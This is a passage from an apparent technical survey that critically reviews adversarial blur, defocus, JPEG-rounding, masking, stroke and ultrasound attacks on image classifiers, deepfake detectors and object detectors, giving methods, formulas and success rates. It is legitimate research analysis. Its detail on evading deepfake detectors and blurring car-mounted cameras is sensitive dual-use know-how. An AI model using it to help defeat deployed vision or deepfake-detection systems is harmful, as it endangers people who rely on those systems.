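*Blurring Fools the Network* (Zhao and Li, December 2020) reports much higher success with a much simpler blur. It begins with a method called peak suppression, which works on the features inside a network. Convolutional networks tend to respond strongly at the positions of an object's key parts. Peak suppression changes the picture to shrink the gap between the highest value and the average in each of the deepest feature maps, and it stops as soon as the label changes. In one example, the label changed from tractor to "manhole cover" after 12 rounds.

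Peak suppression produced error rates of 97.6% on DenseNet121 and 99.0% on ResNet-50. It restricts pixels only by keeping their values between 0 and 1. Because new pixels don't have to be averages of old ones, the method is closer to an additive-noise attack without a norm limit than to a blur attack. Zhao and Li nevertheless call it blurring at the level of features, and the altered pictures look less clear than the originals.

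Zhao and Li's second attack does blur the picture, using a Gaussian kernel 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels across. It searches for the standard deviation σ separately for red, green and blue, starting at σ = 10 and following the gradient for up to 5,000 rounds, again stopping when the label changes. They used 250 ImageNet pictures, 50 each of thrones, tractors, mushrooms, turtles and breastplates. Between the 3-pixel and 9-pixel kernels, the error rate rose from 44.1% to 96.1% on DenseNet121 and from 47.6% to 95.2% on ResNet-50.

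The starting point leaves the search little to do. In a 9-pixel kernel, the outermost pixel along an axis is four pixels from the centre. At σ = 10 its weight, relative to the centre, is

exp(−4² / (2 × 10²)) = exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92.

At σ = 10, even a corner pixel has 0.85 times the weight of the centre. The kernel is therefore almost a box average, in which all 81 pixels count equally, and a larger σ could only bring the weights slightly closer together. The kernel cuts off most of the Gaussian, so the actual blur is about as wide as a full Gaussian with σ = 2.5. Reducing σ would sharpen the picture, which the attacker rarely wants. The gradient is also weak there. By Zhao and Li's formula, a change in σ affects the central weight a thousand times less at σ = 10 than at σ = 1.

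Zhao and Li's results agree with this. They report that a single blur at σ = 10, before any adjustment, turned 97.1% of the pictures into adversarial examples for ResNet18, 98.1% for ResNet-50 and 97.6% for DenseNet121. The attack was much less successful when it started from smaller values of σ, and they conclude that the iterations matter much less than the starting value. Their explanation is that a large starting value lets the attack jump out of a region where small changes in σ don't alter the label. A simpler explanation is that strong blur causes more errors than weak blur.

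The numbers aren't quite consistent, though. The one-step figure for ResNet-50 is 98.1% and the final error rate is 95.2%, but an attack that stops at its first success can't do worse after 5,000 rounds than after one. Perhaps the one-step figures are percentages of the successful attacks only, in which case the first blur fooled ResNet-50 on 0.981 × 95.2%, or about 93%, of all the pictures. On either reading, the optimisation added very little.

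Zhao and Li also don't say how many of the 250 sharp pictures the networks already mislabelled. ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of the ImageNet validation pictures. If that rate held for these five categories, and blur corrected none of the mistakes, the 3-pixel kernel would have turned 31% of the correct answers into wrong ones, rather than 47.6%. The 9-pixel kernel would still have turned about 94% of them.

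Their comparison with other attacks is even harder to interpret. It lists error rates of 20% to 23% for a targeted version of PGD, an attack that normally succeeds almost every time when it has the model's gradients. Zhao and Li say the table is for reference only.

### What makes a blur adversarial

Zhao and Li's strongest result comes from applying one preset kernel to every picture without using the model. This is a fixed blur, so its high error rate should be grouped with Dodge and Karam's results. Zhao and Li partly concede the point when they describe their blur as a warning to developers whose systems already smooth their input, as well as an attack. The warning is reasonable, but a developer would notice a smoothing step that made nearly every answer wrong.

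The broader use of "attack" is still common. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts Gaussian, median and bilateral blur among its camera attacks, with the kernel size or filter settings controlling their strength. Deliberately smearing a camera lens is an attack in the everyday sense, but the resulting error rate measures average damage, not the worst case.

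ABBA adapts its blur to the model and the picture, and the version with equal weights gives some idea of how much this adds. The attacks that follow also raise the question of how many errors a similar change would cause if nobody had chosen it to fool the model.

### Defocus controlled through a depth map

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, answer it for defocus blur. Bokeh is the soft background of a portrait taken with a wide aperture. A point at distance D from the lens spreads over a disk of radius

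r = (A/2) × (f/D) × |D − P| / (P − f),

where A is the diameter of the aperture, f the focal length and P the distance in focus. The radius is zero at D = P and grows as the point moves away from that distance. Huang and colleagues trained a network, CoCNet, to turn a sharp picture and a depth map, which gives the distance of every pixel, into a picture with bokeh. Their attack, AdvBokeh, leaves the sharp picture alone and changes the depth map by PGD, following the gradient back from the classifier through CoCNet.

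The test used 1,000 pictures from the same competition as Guo and colleagues. ResNet-50 labelled 92.3% of the sharp pictures correctly and 86.4% with ordinary bokeh, but only 4.6% after the attack. The attacker's changes must therefore have fooled it on at least 94% of the pictures it labelled correctly with ordinary bokeh. VGG, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 lost between six and nine points to ordinary bokeh and fell below 5% after the attack.

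A second version smooths the changes to the depth map, and a third confines them to the background so that the object stays in focus. The third was the most effective, reducing ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.8%. A person should still have little trouble naming the object.

However, changes in defocus probably do not cause these errors. The depth map runs from 0 to 1, and the basic attack changes no value by more than 0.0003, less than a tenth of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. If the lens focuses at 0.4 and an object stands at 0.8, such a change alters the radius of the blur disk by less than 0.04%, which should not affect any classifier. The attack probably exploits CoCNet itself, which can turn faint noise in the depth map into larger changes in the pixels. CoCNet adds five filtered versions of the picture to the original, using learned kernels and weights, and its formula does not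 require the result to be a true average. AdvBokeh shows how easy it is to hide noise in a soft-looking picture, but it is weak evidence about what a real lens could do.

### Blurring away the traces of a fake face

Attacks on deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or fake, can use blur to remove signs that the picture was generated. Many image generators produce too much very fine detail, and some detectors rely on this. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes the excess with a Gaussian blur, learning a separate σ for each pixel. Each pixel therefore has its own kernel, as in ABBA's free version, but the kernel must be Gaussian and only its width can change.

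The attack alters fake faces to bring the features a detector computes from them closer to those it computes from real faces. It measures the difference between the two sets of features with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy and, unusually, does not use the detector's final output. It combines three alterations: blur, smooth changes in brightness, and additive noise. Together they fooled a ResNet-50 detector on 96.5% to 99.3% of the fakes, depending on where the fakes came from.

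Hou and colleagues tested blur alone only on detectors other than the one that supplied the gradients. It fooled three convolutional networks on 10.3% to 16.5% of the fakes, while noise alone fooled them on 22.5% to 38.6%. On two detectors that examine the frequencies in a picture, blur succeeded on 8.5% and 10.3% of the fakes and noise on only 3.2% and 4.8%. Blur therefore seems to help mainly against detectors that look for the detail it removes, and the combined attack's high success is little evidence of how well blur works alone.

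### Rounding off fine detail

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, also remove detail, but by rounding. Their method adapts JPEG compression. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from an even shade to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient that states its strength. JPEG saves space by rounding the coefficients to multiples of a step q:

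c′ = q × round(c / q).

JPEG takes its quantization steps from a table based on human vision. AdvDrop starts with steps of q = 1, which barely change the image, and uses the classifier's gradient to choose which steps to increase, up to a limit.

Rounding is hard to optimize with gradients because a slight change in q usually has no effect on the result but occasionally makes it jump. AdvDrop replaces rounding with a smooth curve and makes the curve steeper during the search until it is almost the same as rounding. With ordinary rounding instead, the success rate fell from 97.2% to 5.0%.

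Duan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 2,000 pictures that it had labelled correctly before the attack. With q limited to roughly 20, the attack made the model mislabel 98.55% of them. With a limit of about 100, the model mislabelled all of them, and the image files were about 36% smaller on average, which confirms that the pictures had lost information.

The choice of what to remove matters a great deal. When Duan and colleagues deleted the high frequencies, ResNet-50 still labelled 86.5% of the pictures correctly, and when they deleted the middle frequencies, it labelled 84.4% correctly. Only deleting the low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, had a severe effect, reducing accuracy to 30.0%. The optimised attack removes mostly high frequencies, yet it causes many times more errors than deleting all of the high frequencies.

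This suggests that AdvDrop does more than drop information. A step of 80 rounds a coefficient of 37 to 0, but a step of 24 rounds it up to 48 and a step of 70 raises it to 70. By choosing the step q, the attacker can weaken or strengthen a pattern, whereas Gaussian blur weakens every fine pattern. An AdvDrop picture contains less information in the sense that its coefficients take fewer different values, but some of its details are stronger than in the original.

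### Why a chosen wrong label is harder

All the blur attacks on ordinary classifiers described so far are untargeted. Zhao and Li say their method could target a particular label, but they didn't try this because they didn't expect such a constrained change to produce a chosen label.

They picture the constraint as a curve through the space of all possible images, which runs from the sharp original to an almost uniform image as σ increases from zero. An untargeted attack succeeds if the curve enters the region of any of the 999 wrong categories, but a targeted attack needs it to enter one particular region, and most curves will miss it. ABBA can search more widely with its 32 numbers, but it still covers only a tiny part of the space open to an additive-noise attack.

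Blur also works mostly by removing detail. Erasing the outline of a cup's handle may be enough to make "cup" less probable than some other label, but making "zebra" the most probable label requires stripes, which averaging the cup's pixels is unlikely to produce. This fits Zhao and Li's results, in which the network gave its new label a probability below 0.1 for 85.3% of the pictures altered by peak suppression. Their Gaussian blur also led to low-confidence labels.

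The type of change made to an image may largely determine which wrong label the model gives. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) learned one small filter for a whole collection of pictures instead of a separate blur for each. The filter's weights can be negative, so it can sharpen detail as well as smooth it. In one test on ResNet-50, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if labels were spread evenly over 1,000 categories. The filter probably leaves a mesh-like texture. It would suit an attacker who wanted that label, but not one who wanted an unrelated label such as "zebra".

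Warnecke and Rieck add that blurring filters can't match their own filters at the same image quality. But they measure quality by PSNR, one of the measures that Guo and colleagues reject for motion blur, so the comparison may understate what blur can do.

Deepfake detectors are an exception to the general difficulty. They have only two labels, so any wrong answer for a fake face is the one the attacker wants. That label, "real", is also associated with less fine detail, and blur removes fine detail.

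AdvDrop is a more surprising exception. Its targeted version reached the chosen label on 97.2% of the pictures at the lowest limit and on 99.95% at the highest, though it took 500 steps, against 50 for the untargeted attack. Rounding can strengthen a pattern, which helps explain this success. ABBA's free kernels can also push individual pixels up or down, so they might work for targeted attacks too, at least in textured pictures. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) removes features of the original category and adds features from a picture of the target category.

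The need to add content may also explain why noise remains the usual tool against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes attacks that choose a second picture and compute a faint pattern to make the first resemble it in the internal features of several models, with gains that begin to level off only after about 300 rounds. Blurring a photograph of a dog adds nothing that would make it resemble a particular street scene, whichever kernel the attacker chooses.

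Recent work that optimises blur may do so alongside noise. *BlurGuard* (2025), a method for protecting pictures from unwanted editing by AI, learns a noise pattern together with a blur strength for each region. The noise stays within an L∞ limit, and a second term in the objective controls the frequencies in the protected picture.

The blur attacks above were all tested on convolutional networks designed in 2019 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well an optimised blur would work on a vision transformer.

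## Masks placed by gradient or by repeated queries

An attacker who masks an image must choose the mask's position, shape and fill. An attacker who has the model's gradients can adjust these choices in small steps, much as ABBA adjusts its blur weights. Otherwise, the attacker can try many masks on the model and keep the most damaging one.

### Learning the smallest damaging mask

Fong and Vedaldi developed the gradient version to explain a classifier's answers, not to attack it. Their "meaningful perturbation" is the smallest blurred region that sharply lowers the probability of a given label. Let m(u) be 0 for an untouched pixel u and 1 for a deleted one. They look for the mask that minimises

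λ Σ m(u) + f(x′),

where x′ is the masked picture and f(x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The first term puts a price on every deleted pixel, so the search deletes only regions that lower f(x′) enough to be worth it. In their main settings, λ is 0.0001 and the mask is a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. Deleting 100 cells, about 13% of the picture, costs 0.01 and therefore pays off only if the probability falls by more than one percentage point.

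Zeiler and Fergus's grey square covers one position at a time, while a learned mask can delete several regions at once. This matters if a picture contains two dogs and hiding either one alone barely changes the classifier's output.

The learned masks often covered only part of an object, such as the face of a Pekinese or the upper half of a truck. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar, apparently because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. Blurring a box around the truck's rear bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so a badly placed mask can help the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi measured how far the probability fell rather than how often the label changed, so their experiments give no success rate.

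### Why the mask has to be smooth

A mask can lower f(x′) without deleting the object. In a picture of a cup, the search produced fine swirls along the rim. In another picture, it left the pole intact when it should have deleted it, and placed sharp-edged shapes in the sky. These masks exploit quirks of one network, much as additive noise does. They could be useful to an attacker, but they explain the classification poorly because the masked region doesn't contain the evidence for the label.

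Fong and Vedaldi restrict the mask in three ways. The coarse grid, which they enlarge and smooth before applying it, can't draw fine patterns. A total-variation penalty also charges for differences between neighbouring cells. Finally, jitter shifts the picture by up to three pixels relative to the mask, so a pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels brings little benefit. The full objective is

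λ₁ Σ m(u) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|³ + average of f(x′) over the shifts,

where ∇m(u) is the change in the mask from one cell to the next. The cube strongly favours gradual edges. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06.

To check the result, Fong and Vedaldi made the learned masks binary and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The search had used only blur, but the probability fell quickly whether they filled the masked areas with blur, a constant colour or noise. This is good evidence that the masks cover something the network's classification depends on, because a mask that relied on one particular pattern of blur would probably have lost its effect when the filling changed. A comparison with randomly placed masks of the same size would make the evidence stronger.

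### Finding a place for a grey rectangle

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduces a fast masking attack, the rectangular occlusion attack, for training a defence. The attacker can put a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern.

A thorough search for where to place a mask computes the most damaging pattern at every position and keeps the best combination, which takes a lot of computation. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels, moving in steps of five pixels, has 875 positions inside a 224-by-224 picture of a face. Running PGD for 50 steps at each one would take 43,750 gradient computations.

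Wu and colleagues slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture, measure the model's error at each position, and keep the position with the highest error. They then run PGD only at that position to fill the rectangle with noise. The two stages together take 875 ordinary evaluations of the model and 50 gradient steps.

A faster version computes the gradient once, on the uncovered picture. For each possible rectangle, it adds up the squared gradients of the pixels inside, then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest totals, or the top ten for traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels. This shortlist can miss the best position because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a grey rectangle is a large one.

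In the face experiments, the noise inside the rectangle can change each pixel value by up to 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the rectangle starts as mid-grey, its pixels can take any value from black to white.

The two-step search assumes that a good place for plain grey is also a good place for noise. This may not hold, because grey does most damage where it hides the most, while a strong pattern might work just as well on an empty background. In the examples from Wu and colleagues, the rectangles cover the eyes or the upper lip, which they acknowledge also makes the faces harder for people to recognise. They give no success rate for the grey rectangle alone, so the effect of the noise can't be separated from the effect of covering part of the face.

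More recent work confirms that position matters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested patches all over ImageNet pictures, using more than 150 million evaluations. Choosing the position using an automatic outline of the object raised the attack success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement. *IAP* (2025) also chooses a location and then optimises the pattern, but aims to make the patch hard to see.

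### Hiding evidence and painting in new evidence

A mask can hide evidence for the correct label, add evidence for another label, or both. A blurred region mostly hides evidence, while a patch of computed noise can also add it. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest comparison because it tests grey, coloured and textured patches against the same networks.

The grey version of the attack places three rectangles. A small network picks their corners and is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The classifier labels the masked image, and the network gets a larger reward when the correct label's probability is lower and when the rectangles cover less of the image. The coloured version also picks one colour for each rectangle.

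For the textured version, Yang and colleagues prepared 30 synthetic textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The attack picks a texture, cuts a square from it and places it on the picture, adding more squares until the label changes or the attack reaches a limit. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures, 72.8% of which it labelled correctly before the attack. The first row shows an older method by Fawzi and Frossard, which samples the positions and shapes of grey rectangles at random. Each textured square covers 2% of the picture.

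| | Correct after untargeted attack (%) | Average coverage (%) | Chosen label reached (%) | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, random sampling | 0.4 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 71.5 |
| Grey, learned placement | 0.0 | 6.6 | not tested | not tested |
| One colour per rectangle | 0.0 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Textured squares | 0.3 | 3.1 | 97.6 | 7.8 |

Three well-placed grey rectangles are enough to make every classification wrong. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed by covering alone, and adding texture mainly reduces the area needed, here by about half. Texture matters far more in a targeted attack, where it raises success from about 26% to 98% with less than half the coverage.

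Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that single-colour patches remove information without adding any. This is roughly right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because coloured rectangles raised the share of pictures given the chosen label from 0.1% to 25.9%. A rectangle adds its own colour and four edges to the picture. Jain and colleagues saw the same effect with black squares, which made ResNet-50 predict "crossword puzzle".

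The older method's 23.2% hardly counts as an attack, because the method covers more than 70% of the picture. The averages for the better methods also hide large differences. For example, the untargeted textured attack can use up to eight squares, so it may cover as much as 16% of a difficult picture.

### Random search over position and filling

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, use a much simpler search. In each round, the attack makes a random change to the current mask or its filling and queries the model. It keeps the change only if it lowers

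L = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label.

Once L is below zero, the model gives a wrong answer. The changes start large and shrink, so the search covers a wide range before making fine adjustments.

One version recolours 50 scattered pixels, about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 picture. Each pixel gets one of eight colours, with red, green and blue each either off or at full strength. In every round, the attack swaps some of the pixels for others. With 10,000 queries, it brought ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8% and VGG-16's to 98.2%. The best gradient attack with the same 50-pixel limit reached 81.2% and 87.0%. These error rates include pictures that the networks already mislabelled.

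Surprisingly, the attack that doesn't use gradients does better than the one that does. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a pixel either belongs to the chosen 50 or it doesn't, and gradient methods handle such all-or-nothing choices badly.

They also analyse why random search needs so few queries, using a simplified model in which changing a pixel always has the same fixed effect. Suppose that the picture has d pixels and the attacker may change k of them. Any k pixels will do as long as they are all among the m most useful. If each round swaps one pixel, the expected number of queries is

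(d − k) k Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

For d = 50,176 and k = 50, finding exactly the best 50 pixels takes about 4.1 million queries, while finding any 50 of the best 5,000 takes about 2,300. Real networks aren't as simple as this calculation assumes, but it shows how many fewer queries an attacker needs to find a good mask than to find the best one.

The patch version, Patch-RS, uses a single square and in each round either moves it or recolours part of it. Unlike Wu and colleagues' attack, it can still change the square's position after it has started colouring it. A square of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.8% of the picture, fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of the pictures and VGG-16 on 87.8%. A gradient attack that also optimises the location reached 82.2% and 98.3% respectively.

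Half of the pictures needed fewer than about 440 queries on either network, but the averages were 2,808 for ResNet-50 and 2,160 for VGG-16. The hard cases raise the averages, since every failure counts as 10,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues also ran PatchAttack's textured attack with one square of this size, and it fooled ResNet-50 only 49.0% of the time. Its near-perfect results above therefore depended on using a larger area. Patch-RS also succeeded less often when it had to produce a chosen label. Even with a square four times as large and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 55.6% of the pictures for ResNet-50 and 72.7% for VGG-16.

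Sparse-RS belongs on the painting side. Fifty scattered pixels hide almost nothing, so the error must come from what their colours add.

### Several patches of any shape

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches for the number of patches as well as their shapes, positions and contents. The first phase optimises the mask and its contents together using differential evolution, which maintains a set of candidate solutions and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. The second phase refines only the contents, again by trial and selection. A further step merges nearby pieces into connected patches, which would be easier to make as physical objects.

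IMPACT also adds new evidence to the image. Like Wu and colleagues' attack, it finishes the filling after settling the position, but it already takes the filling into account when choosing that position.

### How STROKE adds and refines strokes

Each stroke in STROKE, the scratch-like attack by Gupta and colleagues, has a centre, an angle, a length, a width and one colour. The untargeted attacks in the main comparison fix the length at 24 pixels and the width at one pixel for the 1% setting and two pixels for the 2% setting, so the search chooses only the centre, angle and colour.

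In the add phase, STROKE tries 25 random strokes on the current picture, one query each, and keeps the one that leaves the original label with the lowest probability. It then repeats this step on the updated picture. It always keeps the best of the 25, even if all of them raise the probability, so some early strokes may not help the attack or may even set it back.

When the average coverage reaches the threshold, or the number of strokes reaches its maximum, STROKE switches permanently to the refine phase. It removes one stroke, redraws the others in their original order and tries 25 replacements. It keeps a replacement only if it lowers the probability further. STROKE then repeats this with each stroke in turn, starting again at the first after it reaches the last. In an untargeted attack, it stops attacking a picture as soon as the label changes.

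Refinement helps most when the area is small. On ResNet-50, with strokes of 18 by 2 pixels, the add phase alone succeeded on 64.0% of the pictures at the 1% setting, and both phases together succeeded on 84.6%. At the 2% setting, refinement raised the success rate from 95.6% to 99.4%.

Part of the gain may simply come from extra queries. With 36 pixels per stroke, the add phase at 1% probably ended after between 350 and 1,000 rounds, while the full attack could use 10,000. An attacker could spend the remaining rounds restarting with new strokes, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how well that works.

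### Success rates and the comparison with other attacks

The main test uses 500 ImageNet pictures that the model labels correctly. The table gives success rates (%) at the nominal 1% setting with up to 10,000 queries. "Textured" is the attack from PatchAttack.

| | ResNet-50, any wrong label | VGG-16, any wrong label | ViT-B/16, any wrong label | ResNet-50, chosen label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT-B/16, chosen label |
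|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 31.8 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| IMPACT | 90.0 | 94.6 | 88.4 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 30.6 |
| Patch-RS | 88.2 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 9.2 |
| Textured | 51.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 6.8 |

STROKE has the highest untargeted success rate on all three models, though its lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50 is only 2.8 percentage points, or 14 pictures. IMPACT does better than STROKE in targeted attacks on ResNet-50.

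Gupta and colleagues took the figures for the other three attacks from the IMPACT paper instead of running all the attacks under the same conditions. They did run a matched comparison for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting, where the success rate was 98.4% for STROKE, 95.8% for IMPACT and 92.4% for Patch-RS. STROKE took 0.22 seconds per picture, Patch-RS 0.77 and IMPACT 22.5. STROKE's advantage over IMPACT is therefore much clearer in speed than in success rate.

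They also reran Patch-RS on other models. At 1%, it reached 83.3% on ResNet-50 and 82.1% on ViT-B/16, somewhat below the published figures in the table. But at 2% on ViT-B/16 it reached 94.3%, above the published 91.8% and less than one point below STROKE's 95.2%. Reusing published figures doesn't seem to have favoured STROKE consistently, but it makes small differences unreliable.

Area is a more serious problem for the comparison. The other attacks limit the coverage of each picture, but STROKE limits the average coverage over a batch, including pictures it has already finished. Most of these have few strokes, so they keep the average low and let STROKE keep adding strokes to the difficult pictures.

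On VGG-16, STROKE needed an average of 231 rounds at the 1% setting, or about ten strokes per picture. Ten strokes of 24 pixels cover roughly 0.5% of the picture, so a run of average length probably never reached the threshold and may never have started the refine phase. A picture that took 2,000 rounds would have received 80 strokes, covering up to 3.8% of it, unless the run reached the limit on the number of strokes first. The 100% success rate on VGG-16 is therefore compatible with an average coverage well below 1%, but it doesn't show that 1% is enough for every picture.

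### Whether strokes hide or paint

Colour makes a moderate difference. At the 2% setting, white strokes fooled ResNet-50 on 95.2% of the pictures and ViT-B/16 on 91.4%. When the search could also choose colours, those rates rose to 98.4% and 95.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries on average. The strokes' positions and angles must therefore account for most of the success.

The exact shape matters less. Gupta and colleagues replaced rectangular strokes of 18 by 2 pixels with circles and ellipses of about the same area. On ResNet-50, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to between 95.2% and 96.8%. On ViT-B/16, two kinds of ellipse did slightly better than the rectangles. These results give little reason to think the attack depends on thin strokes, though such strokes may be convenient for an attacker.

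White strokes probably don't work mainly by hiding the object. Each filter in ResNet-50's first layer covers 7 by 7 pixels, so a stroke one pixel wide hides only about a seventh of the area under a filter, but a white line on a dark background can produce a strong response of its own. The grey rectangles in PatchAttack covered 6.6% of the picture on average to defeat ResNet-50, over three times the nominal coverage of the white strokes. This comparison is rough because PatchAttack used only three rectangles and counted success differently.

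A more direct test would keep the finished strokes in place and replace their colour with a blurred copy of the picture. If the label remained wrong, hiding the parts under the strokes would be enough to explain the error. Fong and Vedaldi's masks passed a similar test when their filling changed. Gupta and colleagues compared white strokes with coloured ones, but ran a new search for each, so the positions changed as well.

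The targeted results are the best evidence that STROKE can add misleading visual content to a picture as well as hide what is there. For these attacks, Gupta and colleagues shortened the strokes to six pixels, making them coloured specks. At the 1% setting, about 80 specks made ViT-B/16 assign a randomly chosen target label to 69.6% of the pictures. Merely hiding 1% of a picture could hardly make a network choose one particular label out of 999.

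## Attacks made with real cameras and objects

STROKE and the other attacks described so far change the image file directly. An attacker who can't reach the file has to make a camera record the change. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) divides such attacks into those that alter the object, for instance with a patch on a stop sign, and those that interfere with the camera. Masking mostly suits attacks on the object and blurring mostly suits attacks on the camera, although an attacker can also mask part of the image by covering part of the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that a sticker on the lens can make ImageNet classifiers give a chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time.

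A camera rarely reproduces a computed change exactly. To measure how much this reduces an attack's success rate, we need results for both images altered by software and images in which a camera captured the same alteration, but few studies report both.

### Moving a camera along ABBA's path

Guo and colleagues had to simplify ABBA before a camera could imitate its blur. They gave all N shifted copies of the picture the same weight, 1/N, to match a camera moving at constant speed. They also made the object and the background share one movement, because moving the camera shifts both. Finally, they used the object's distance and the camera's settings to convert the movement from pixels into metres. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by a distance L, an object at distance D shifts by about

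s = f L / D

pixels. With f = 1,000, shifting a car 10 metres away by 30 pixels takes a movement of 0.3 metres.

They tested this in AirSim, a simulator that renders realistic scenes, supplies the true distance of every object and moves the camera exactly as instructed. The scene was a neighbourhood with 70 cars. For each car, they chose a viewpoint from which a network such as Inception-v3 labelled it correctly, and computed an adversarial blur from the sharp picture. They then moved the camera in a straight line along the computed path, took N pictures on the way and averaged them. The table gives the success rates (%) for blur computed against Inception-v3.

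| | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed blur | 97.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Captured blur | 85.3 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 |

The captured blur was nearly as effective as the computed one on Inception-v3 but had little effect on the other three networks. Retention was between 85% and 92% for the computed pictures and between 11% and 17% for the captured ones. Guo and colleagues note that the captured pictures don't easily fool other networks, but they don't explain why.

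The number of trials is also unclear. With one trial for each of the 70 cars, 68 successes would be 97.1% and 69 would be 98.6%, so 97.6% would be impossible. All eight percentages fit 82 trials to within 0.1 points. Some cars may have appeared from more than one viewpoint, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives such a count. If there were 82 trials, the captured blur fooled Inception-v3 in 70 of them and Inception-v4 in eight.

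### Why the captured blur fooled only one network

Guo and colleagues didn't report results for a camera moving the same distance in an arbitrary direction, which would be the natural baseline. The results from the other three networks are a partial substitute. These networks mislabelled only 10% to 15% of the same captured pictures, so the blur can't have been strong enough to make the cars generally unrecognisable. Unless Inception-v3 is far more sensitive to blur than these related networks, most of its errors must come from the choice of path. This is fairly good evidence that a blur optimised for one model can still cause errors in that model when a camera produces it, at least in a simulator.

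The low rates also rule out the explanation that the computed blur succeeded on the other networks because they already mislabelled most of the sharp pictures. If Inception-v4 had done so, it would probably have mislabelled the captured ones too.

One possible cause of the drop is that ABBA treats the scene as flat. In the example above, software shifts everything by 30 pixels, but a camera that moves 0.3 metres shifts a house 40 metres away by only 7.5 pixels. The captured background is therefore sharper than the computed one. Another possible cause is that shifting a picture in software leaves a strip at one edge with no scenery to fill it, whereas a moving camera records the real scenery there. An artificial strip might disturb all four networks.

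The weights may matter as well. The description of the experiment suggests that the computed blur also used equal weights, but the results table labels it ABBA, which normally optimises them. Equal weights alone probably don't explain the collapse, since digital blur with equal weights kept about half of its success on two of these networks in a separate test. A scene in which everything is the same distance from the camera would show how much depth contributes, and cropping the edges would test the other explanation.

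### Five photographs with a phone

Guo and colleagues also tried the attack on a real cup. They photographed it with a mobile phone, computed a blur that made Inception-v3 mislabel the image, and then moved the phone in the computed direction during a longer exposure. Inception-v3 also mislabelled the resulting photograph. They ignored the cup's distance from the phone and found a suitable length of movement by trial and error. The supplement shows four more examples.

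These photographs show that a hand-held phone can produce a blur that fools the source model, but without a count of failed attempts, we can't calculate a success rate. Adjusting the movement by hand also gives the attacker several tries, so some of the success may come from repetition rather than from the computed path. We have no results for the phone pictures on the other three networks, so we don't know whether the collapse in the simulator also happens with a real camera.

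### Blurring a picture with sound

*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can blur a phone's pictures without moving the phone, by playing ultrasound at its motion sensors. These sensors measure movement through tiny suspended masses, and sound near a mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate. The sensor then registers movement that isn't happening, and the image stabiliser blurs the picture by compensating for it.

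The amount of blur depends on the false gyroscope reading and the exposure time. A false rotation of ω radians per second turns the picture by ωT radians over an exposure of T seconds. For example, 0.5 radians per second around the lens axis turns the picture about one degree in 1/30 of a second, which smears a point 600 pixels from the centre over about 10 pixels. Ji and colleagues found that 10 watts from 1.1 metres away was enough to produce a false gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians per second.

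The attack targeted object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and label each one. The three tasks were hiding an object, making the detector report one that wasn't there, and changing an object's label. The search for a damaging blur was a query attack, since it used only the detector's labels and confidence scores. It used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on a statistical model of the earlier ones.

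The simulated attacks used 200 pictures from each of two collections of driving scenes and were tested on five detectors. Hiding an object succeeded every time. Creating an object of any kind succeeded on 69.5% to 97.9% of the pictures, and changing an object's label to any other label succeeded on 67.0% to 99.6% of the objects. Producing a particular wrong answer was much harder, as it was with blur attacks on classifiers.

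The researchers mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a car, placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. They recorded a five-second video for each task in each of four places and ran one detector, Faster R-CNN, on the frames. The table compares the average success rates in simulation, which vary by detector and image dataset, with the share of captured frames on which the attack succeeded. All figures are percentages.

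| | Simulated | City lane | Crossroad | Tunnel | Campus road |
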